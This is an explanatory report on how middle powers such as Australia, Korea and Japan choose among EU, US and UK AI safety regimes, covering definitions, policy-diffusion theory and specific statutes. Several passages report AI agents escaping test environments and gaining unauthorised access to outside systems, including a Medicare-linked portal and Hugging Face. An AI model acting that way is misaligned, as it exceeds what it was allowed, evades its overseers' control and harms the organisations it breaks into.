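# How Middle Powers Choose Which Foreign AI Safety Regimes to Import

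## What is a middle power in AI, and what can it import?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI models, but people use those models almost everywhere. Governments in other countries have to decide how to protect the public from the risks of models built abroad. Most build on what other governments have already done. Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, for example, have each borrowed a different mix of rules, institutions and testing practices from the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom.

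Policy writers call these countries middle powers. The term comes from international relations, where scholars have never agreed on a definition. Some classify states by military and economic weight, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies or how their diplomats describe them. For AI, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how others use frontier models and what the models' developers must demonstrate. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

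Position matters because a developer decides much of what a model can do before any foreign customer sees it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, but people can generate the images wherever the model is available. The Canadian or Australian government can ban the images and prosecute the people who make them. But it has no licensing power over the developer, and can influence it only through something the developer wants, usually access to customers.

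Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer if, by outside estimates, one of its companies had used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training by 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from Californian law. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both below the threshold. Canada is a borderline case, since one large training run could change its classification.

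Other writers define the group differently. Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, asks what a country contributes to an economy dominated by AI and what strategic leverage it holds. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* includes much of Europe along with Japan, India and Canada, while Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) gives the UK and Canada as its examples. Size may be a poor guide. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, locates power in particular parts of the supply chain and notes that Germany and Korea purify about 69 percent of China's silicon.

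The UK and the EU both meet the test of position, so two of the three regimes from which the five countries borrow belong to middle powers. They also write rules for models that American companies build. But they have a record of supplying rules and methods to others, which Australia and South Korea mostly lack.

### The basic terms

A *safety regime* is the set of laws, guidance, institutions and testing practices that a jurisdiction uses to try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The EU's regime includes the AI Act of 2024, a code of practice for model developers and an AI Office that supervises them. Such regimes mix *binding law*, which creates enforceable duties, with *soft law*, which consists of guidance, codes or standards that carry no legal penalty of their own. Korea's Framework Act on AI, also known as the AI Basic Act, is binding law. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework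 for Generative AI is soft law. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law. The distinction can mislead, though, because companies may treat soft law as binding. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

The EU act's category for models is the *general-purpose AI model*, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The same model may power both a tutoring app and a bank's customer service line. Some lawmakers identify the most capable of these, called frontier models, by their *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, while California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets its frontier threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations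 would therefore fall under the EU presumption but not California's definition.

Models with such capabilities carry what EU law calls *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as help with making a biological weapon. Developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks of this kind in a written *safety framework*. It might state the level of hacking skill at which the company would hold a model back. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the Australian government wants frontier developers to keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

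A *serious incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm, as each law defines it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, requires an outcome such as death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. An AI agent that broke into a government website and damaged nothing might not meet that definition, although a roughly similar break-in prompted Australia's latest plans.

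An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks, usually without enforcement powers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and among them only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

Two further terms describe relations between regimes. The *Brussels effect* is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because companies apply them worldwide or because other governments copy them. An example of the first is a developer that runs its EU safety tests once and sells the same model everywhere. *Interoperability* is the degree to which compliance with one regime counts towards compliance with another. The EU and South Korean regimes would be interoperable on incident reporting, for example, if a developer could send Seoul the report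 it had written for Brussels.

### What a government can take

Vocabulary is the easiest part of a foreign regime to import. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed by Schwab and colleagues have defined general-purpose AI or some part of it, such as generative AI. But only five of their twenty binding instruments contain a definition, so most of these jurisdictions define the terms only in non-binding documents. None of the other jurisdictions in the survey has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose AI models by name.

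Thresholds, which let a developer find out whether a law applies by checking a number, are rarer. Only the EU and Korea use one as a capability trigger. Elsewhere, developers have to judge whether they fit a written description. The Australian government, for example, describes frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). However, ITIF, a Washington think tank, calls Korea's compute thresholds blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025).

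Unlike a definition, a duty requires developers to act. The EU and Korea are again the two places with binding, economy-wide duties in force that require model providers to assess risk. Schwab and colleagues are less clear about testing. They say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds a model developer to evaluate its model, but in their detailed findings they say that Article 30 of Korea's act applies to the developer.

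Governments can import an institution without importing legal duties. For most of 2026, Australia had an AI safety institute like the UK's but no general duties like those the EU imposes. The Australian government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, with work to start in early 2026, and said that it would join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes alongside the UK, Canada, Japan and Korea. The announcement brought no new binding obligations, according to Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*. The institute monitors and analyses frontier models and supports regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not propose mandatory duties for frontier developers, and a regulator to enforce them, until 10 November 2026, and the government has set no date for the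 bill.

A country can be just as selective within a single statute. Korea's act has a category of high-impact AI that corresponds to the EU's high-risk category. But *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the act has no counterpart to the EU's list of uses banned for carrying "unacceptable risk".

A country can import testing methods without adopting any law. Singapore publishes voluntary toolkits, including the AI Verify Testing Framework and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Another government could adopt either one, but would still have to decide what counts as passing. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen kinds of check in the instruments they read, from safety testing to audit. In the great majority of provisions, the drafters named a check without stating a benchmark or a condition for failure.

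Finally, a middle power can recognize another regulator's findings. An Australian regulator could accept a test by the UK's AI Security Institute as the independent evaluation that Albanese wants to require. Australia would need fewer testers, and the developer would avoid a second examination. But if the British testers missed a danger, Australia would miss it too.

### How policies spread between states

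Similar rules in two countries do not prove that one copied the other. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) gives the example of people who open umbrellas when it starts to rain without imitating one another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists governments keep of their own AI systems, adds that the vocabulary for describing AI systems is limited, so drafters who never read each other's work may produce similar texts.

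Political scientists call the spread of a policy "diffusion" only when one government's choice depends on earlier choices elsewhere. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006) to a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy takes independent choice as the null hypothesis and gives four alternatives: learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

Australia's 2026 proposal shows how hard the null hypothesis is to reject. The government acted after a domestic shock, when OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists the resulting duties as independent evaluation, security controls and rapid notification of incidents. These resemble rules that other jurisdictions had already written,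 so the government may have had a domestic motive but imported the text.

**Learning.** A government learns when evidence from abroad changes its beliefs about what works. Maggetti and Gilardi therefore argue that any valid measure of learning must include information about success. In an AI case, this could be a ministry paper, written before the decision, that cites results such as dangers the UK institute's tests had uncovered or what compliance with the EU act had cost companies. Timing can rule out learning. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes learning from imitation, in which a government adopts a rule before data on its success exist. Korea's National Assembly passed its Framework Act in December 2024, the same year as the EU act, so it can have learned little from European enforcement.

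Politicians also learn about the politics of a policy by watching other jurisdictions. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) describes how politicians in other Swiss cantons quickly proposed burqa bans after 65.4 percent of voters in Ticino approved one. A minister who shelved an AI bill after watching the EU postpone parts of its AI Act might likewise have learned about politics without learning anything about safety.

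**Competition** means that a government sets policy to win or keep investment, customers or skilled people that could go elsewhere. A stated wish for investment is weak evidence of competition, because it fits almost any policy. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* describes Japan's AI Promotion Act as light-touch, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* quotes its aim of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". The Australian government says its mandatory duties will attract investment too. To demonstrate competition, a researcher would have to identify a country's rivals, perhaps for data centres, and show that it changed its rules after they changed theirs and responded more to close rivals than to distant ones.

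Coercion occurs when a powerful state changes a weaker one's policy by attaching penalties or rewards to it. Simmons and colleagues ask for evidence of who applied the pressure, that this actor wanted the policy in question, and how the pressure worked. For AI, an American trade official might name a draft law as a barrier, and a country that depends heavily on American buyers or chips might withdraw the draft soon afterwards. Even this sequence may not prove coercion. Simmons and colleagues cite research showing that governments often accept International Monetary Fund loans because they want someone else to impose the conditions. A cabinet that already disliked its own AI bill could similarly use a threat from Washington as a reason to drop it.

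Maggetti and Gilardi leave coercion off their list because, they argue, no central actor directs diffusion. The disagreement is about how to define diffusion. Either way, a country that drops a rule under threat has made its choice because of another country.

Governments sometimes emulate their peers, adopting a policy because those peers regard it as the proper thing to have, whatever its effects. Signs of emulation include adoption without any results to cite, and adoption by states that cannot carry the policy out. Simmons and colleagues mention the International Labour Organization's treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, which many countries ratified, although welfare spending rose only in the developed ones. AI safety institutes are a plausible case of emulation. Governments with very different legal systems have set them up within a few years, and none of the national institutes that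 Schwab and colleagues examined has enforcement powers. But the same pattern would appear if each government had concluded for itself that it needed technical staff before it could write sensible rules. Membership of the same international network doesn't show which explanation is right, since governments can get information from a network as easily as norms.

The mechanisms often operate together. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of all four: cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with neighbours, imitated larger cities and yielded to state governments. Five countries are too few for that kind of statistical analysis, but *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion* (Starke, 2013) argues that systematic comparison of cases can still help to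 distinguish the mechanisms. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reviewed studies of economic and political liberalisation and found strong support for competition and emulation. They judged that fully rational learning requires more information than governments can gather. The shortage of information is probably worse for AI, where even the EU act dates only from 2024. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* treats whether that act strongly influenced the Korean and Japanese laws as an open empirical question.

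The table shows the position in early December 2026. The Korean and Japanese dates come from PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different*.

| Country | Main instrument | Binding? | Date and status | Safety institute | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Proposed duties for frontier developers, with a new regulator | Not yet | Announced 10 November 2026; no date for the bill | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | White; EconoTimes; Bird & Bird |
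| Canada | "AI for All" strategy | No | 2026 | Yes, since renamed the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute | Schwab and colleagues |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | A statute, but one that relies on cooperation | In force 4 June 2025 | Yes | IAPP; PPC Land; Schwab and colleagues |
| Korea | Framework Act on AI | Yes | Enacted 21 January 2025; in force 22 January 2026 | Yes | PPC Land; Schwab and colleagues |
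| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | No | 2024 | Yes | Schwab and colleagues |

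## What do the EU, the US and the UK each offer to copy?

In December 2026, a government that wants to copy a regime for frontier models can choose from four. The EU and the UK offer one each, and the United States offers two because the federal government and several states disagree about whether developers need binding duties.

These regimes apply to a developer at different times and on different terms. Suppose an American company with several billion dollars in annual revenue plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sell access to it in Europe, the United States and Britain.

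### The EU: legal duties and a regulator

The company's first European deadline may fall before training ends. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that knows its model will pass 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks. In its notification, the company can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end the day it informs the company. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so arguing doesn't delay them. A small laboratory that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations inefficiently might succeed, but a company at twenty times the threshold probably would not.

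The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ but requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

Some duties apply to every general-purpose model, whatever its risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the act, requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its limits. Providers must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training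 content. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Most companies that adapt someone else's model also avoid the obligations placed on model providers. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A Korean firm that fine-tunes an American model for European hospitals would almost never reach that level.

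*Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from developing, selling or using the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect both the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

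These phrases are broad, and most developers rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to interpret them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Canada's Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

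Much of the practical detail is in the Code rather than the act. For incidents, for example, the safety chapter replaces "undue delay" with deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to a person's health. A foreign parliament that copied only Article 55 would have to write these details itself.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale into line. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover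 of €5 billion could therefore be fined up to €150 million.

The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical dialogue with developers, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It soon began to use the mildest of those powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to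 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are the first real test of the act. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

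Some lawyers doubt that the act covers the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If that excludes models under test, the AI Office can police only what a company sells, and both incidents began in the laboratory. The opposing argument rests on Article 55, which covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model, and on the requirement that developers notify the Commission before they release one. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point, and a country that copied the definition today would have the same uncertainty in its own law.

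### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the act shortly before enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Its most important change delays the rules for *high-risk systems*, the act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and border control. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts or toys. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

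The Omnibus left the duties for frontier models largely unchanged. *Article 51* and *Article 53* carry no marked amendments in the consolidated text, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the bill was under negotiation that the delay would not affect the AI Office's powers over model providers. The Omnibus also made EU rules stricter in some respects. It bans AI systems intended to produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and systems that foreseeably produce either because the provider took no reasonable precautions. It also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

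The EU postponed the AI Act's rules on applications and began enforcing its rules on models within about a week of each other, so a foreign government that heard only that the Act had been "delayed" could draw the wrong lesson. A government that copies the high-risk rules before December 2027 will be copying rules that the EU has not yet applied to any company.

### Washington: standards and testing by consent

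In the US, where our company is based, it has no general federal duty to assess its model, submit it for testing or report an accident. At the federal level, other countries can copy a voluntary management standard and a testing body that companies can choose to work with.

The standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions. An organisation *governs* by deciding who is responsible for AI risks, *maps* where and how it will use a system, *measures* the risks it has found and *manages* them by priority. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes might put a named doctor in charge, list who could be hurt by an omission, count the omissions in a sample of notes and then decide whether a nurse must check every summary.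 In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, covering risks such as help with weapons and confident falsehoods. The framework sets no compute threshold or penalty, and it suits the hospital at least as well as the model's developer. It is a method for running an organisation, so a government that adopts it still has to decide what level of risk from a frontier model is too high.

The testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and American competitiveness. Our company could sign a similar agreement, or decline and keep its right to sell its model.

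### The states: publish a plan and keep to it

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed the first of the three laws, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

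Our company exceeds both SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the $500 million in revenue at which the heaviest duties begin. It must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

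California lets the company decide which tests to run and how much risk to accept, and the state can penalise it for breaking the limits it writes. This spares legislators from writing technical rules that would soon go out of date, though a company that writes a vague framework makes few commitments it could break. The EU's Code also has developers write their own frameworks, but under the AI Act the Commission can demand better risk mitigation even from a company that has done everything it promised.

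The reporting rules also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues (2026), who compared California's SB 53 with the EU act and found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count. Neither requires reports of near misses. If a model tried to escape its test environment ten times and a technician stopped it each time, the company might have nothing to report under either law.

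New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes duties close to California's for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such duty in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No one has yet done an audit under the law, so a foreign government that copies it now has no results to learn from.

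### Why are there two American offers?

A US state can regulate companies that do business there unless federal law overrides the state's rules (preemption). Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI, which leaves room for states to pass their own.

The federal government has tried to block state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to strip it out. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order only directs federal agencies, so it can't repeal a California statute.

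Lawmakers in both chambers have since drafted bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June 2026 House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) explains that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into statute. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal had displaced the state laws by November, when New York was registering developers.

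The legal difference reflects a difference of purpose. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose supporters include Amazon and Microsoft, argues that US federal policy since 2025 has sought influence over the whole AI industry, mainly to win a race with China. California and New York have stayed closer to the Biden administration's approach, and CERRE calls the tension between state and federal policy unresolved.

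The American approach is therefore an unstable example for other countries to copy. If the Senate draft became law, the federal government would be able to block AI models, which California cannot do, and this would undercut a minister who had cited Washington as a reason to have no binding rules. A minister who copies SB 53 will be adopting a type of law that the president has told his lawyers to challenge.

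### The UK: an institute without a statute

Britain has no general AI statute, and our company doesn't need permission to release its model there. The AI Security Institute will probably ask for early access to the model.

The government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and focuses on models' dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, and on how well their safeguards hold. The company and the institute agree on what access the testers will have and for how long. The testers probe the model, for instance by trying to persuade it to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and tell the company what they found. The company decides what to fix and whether to delay the release.

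The institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill. The government has tried to make it more secure by signing memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, but neither is legally binding. The companies benefit from expert testing by people who may know things about weapons that no private laboratory does. The arrangement has also produced results that a regulator limited to paperwork would never see. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the institute reported nineteen events, across ten runs of its own capability tests, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A government that copies the institute will therefore need secure facilities as well as skilled testers, because testing a capable agent can cause the harm that the tester is looking for.

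Once a British business uses the model, existing regulators oversee its use. A 2023 white paper asked them to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields. A bank that uses our company's model to screen loan applications answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, and to the Information Commissioner for its use of personal data. Neither supervises how the developer trains the model. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has passed no such law. In this respect Britain resembles the countries that copy it, and CERRE groups it with Canada, Japan and Singapore, which favour soft law.

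### What would each demand of a copier?

**Legislative time.** The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its duties for frontier models until August 2026, more than five years later. A country that copies the Act's text could save some of that time, but would still need its own version of the guidelines and the Code, or a clause that accepts the European ones. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and it was in force within a year, although he had already fought over SB 1047 for most of 2024. The British institute and the NIST framework required no new statute, so a cabinet can copy them within months, and the next cabinet can drop them just as quickly.

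**Technical staff** are harder to import than legal text. Pour Demain, a European think tank, judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The AI Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The UK's institute employs more than 100 technical staff and competes for them with the companies whose models it tests. Few middle powers have that many specialists to spare. California needs fewer people because its officials mostly receive documents, but someone still has to be able to judge whether a safety framework is serious. Illinois hands part of the checking to private auditors. A small country could do the same if it could find qualified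 firms that don't depend on the developers for most of their business.

The EU's penalties rely on the size of its market. Any parliament can write "3 percent of worldwide turnover" into a bill, but developers take the EU's threat seriously because leaving would mean giving up about 450 million potential users. Australia has fewer than 30 million people and Singapore about six million. A company that disliked a smaller country's demand might withhold its model there instead of complying.

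California has a different advantage, which no middle power can copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, so its courts can reach their offices, executives and bank accounts. An Australian statute with the same wording would be harder to enforce against a company that may have only a sales team in Sydney. But a developer that has already published a framework under California's law could send the Australian government the same document. Complying would take little extra work, so the developer would have little reason to leave Australia over such a law.

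In practice, an EU-style regulator differs from a British-style institute in its **access to models**. The AI Office can demand access and fine a company that refuses. The UK has to ask, but it asked early, built up a staff that developers wanted to work with, and has Google DeepMind's head office in London. A new institute in Ottawa or Seoul would be asking busy companies for time in the last weeks before a release, when American and British testers are already in the queue. It could still test any model after release as an ordinary customer, and download open-weight models such as DeepSeek's without permission. A government could learn from such tests about the models its citizens already use, but the results would come too late to influence the developer's decision to release them.

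## Why did Korea pass a binding law, and how European is it?

Of the five countries, only South Korea has a law in force that places safety duties on frontier developers. Its AI Basic Act shares much vocabulary with the EU AI Act, but the threshold for its frontier rules looks more American than European, and much of the act is a programme for building a Korean AI industry.

### From nineteen bills to one act

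The National Assembly elected in April 2024 soon had 19 AI bills before it. Members of the governing party sponsored five, opposition members sponsored twelve, and the two sides jointly sponsored two, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The parties could apparently agree on AI though they agreed on little else, and the Assembly passed a merged bill on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol.

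Published dates for the act differ, mostly because some writers use the date of the vote and others the date of promulgation. KLRI (2026), the state institute that translates Korean statutes, gives 21 January 2025 as the promulgation date of Act No. 20676. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

A Korean basic act, or framework act, sets out principles and duties in general terms. The government fills in the details by presidential decree, which needs no vote in parliament, and the responsible ministry adds notifications and guidelines. The Ministry of Science and ICT published a first draft of the decree in September 2025. The president signed the final version on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The decree took effect the next day, although companies had been given a year to prepare for the act itself.

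By then the Assembly had amended the act, passing the changes on 30 December 2025. The government promulgated them on 20 January 2026. Some took effect with the act, and the rest were due on 21 July with a revised decree. The revisions described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) mostly promote the use of AI. They include priority for some AI products in public procurement and a wider definition of the people who may need help to use AI, such as job seekers and farmers.

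Fines are unlikely before 22 January 2027. The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will generally defer investigations and fines, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The exception is serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Officials have said they may extend the period. The law's duties already apply, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo stresses in a column published by 정 (2026), *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*.

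### What does Article 32 require?

Article 32 sets out the duties for frontier models. A company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's life, including development. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. If a developer found during training that its model could help with hacking, for example, it would have to reduce the risk, watch for misuse after release and tell the ministry what it had done. The article does not prescribe adversarial testing or require the developer to protect the model against attack, which are two of the EU's four duties for such models.

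The decree limits these duties to systems that meet three conditions at once, as 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*:

- training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it could have a broad and grave impact on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls outside Article 32, however dangerous it is. A model far above the compute threshold might also fall outside it once newer technology has overtaken the model.

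In September 2025 the government thought that no model, in Korea or abroad, met all three conditions, but it expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. It still held that view when the act took effect, as Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. This is hard to reconcile with outside estimates of training compute. Schwab and colleagues, who use the same threshold, count the United States as host to a frontier developer. The ministry may have distrusted the estimates, since developers seldom publish their compute, or it may have decided that no model met the other two conditions. Models have since become far more capable, but no official appears to have named one that is covered, so Article 32 might now bind several American companies or none.

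By the same estimates, no Korean company had reached 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026, so for now Korea's duties for frontier models could apply only to foreign companies. Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, argue that Korea's rules apply in practice to every frontier developer because all of them have Korean users. That may be true of the act's labelling rules, but the government has not yet shown that it is true of Article 32.

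These duties, which Korean officials described as the first of their kind in the world, took effect after both the EU's duties for models with systemic risk and California's SB 53.

Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting an incident to the ministry, whereas California allows 15 days. The act leaves such details to a ministry notification. The ministry put two draft notifications out for comment until 21 January 2026 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). It is unclear whether it has adopted final rules on incident reporting. Haggard and McKinney wrote in August 2026 that it was still drawing up notices and safety guidelines. In November the head of Korea's AI Safety Institute was still proposing a procedure for Korea to get information about foreign incidents that harm Korean users.

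### Which parts resemble the EU act?

The act's definition of an AI system is close to the EU's. Both cover systems that infer predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying degrees of autonomy. But both also resemble the definition the OECD adopted in 2023, and Korea is an OECD member, so Korean drafters could have written theirs without consulting the EU act.

Korea's category of high-impact AI is a closer match to EU law. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a Georgetown University translation, lists ten areas, including energy, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. Most of them are also on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The EU list has separate entries for migration and the courts, as FPF's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows, while the Korean list defines many of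 its areas by reference to domestic statutes such as the Drinking Water Management Act. Korea requires companies that offer high-impact AI to manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, protect users, keep people in charge and keep records, much as the EU does.

It is uncertain which foreign law Korea drew on for its rules on "high-impact" AI. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act used the same term, and an analysis by the Taiwanese university NYCU finds articles similar to Korea's in both the Canadian bill and the EU act.

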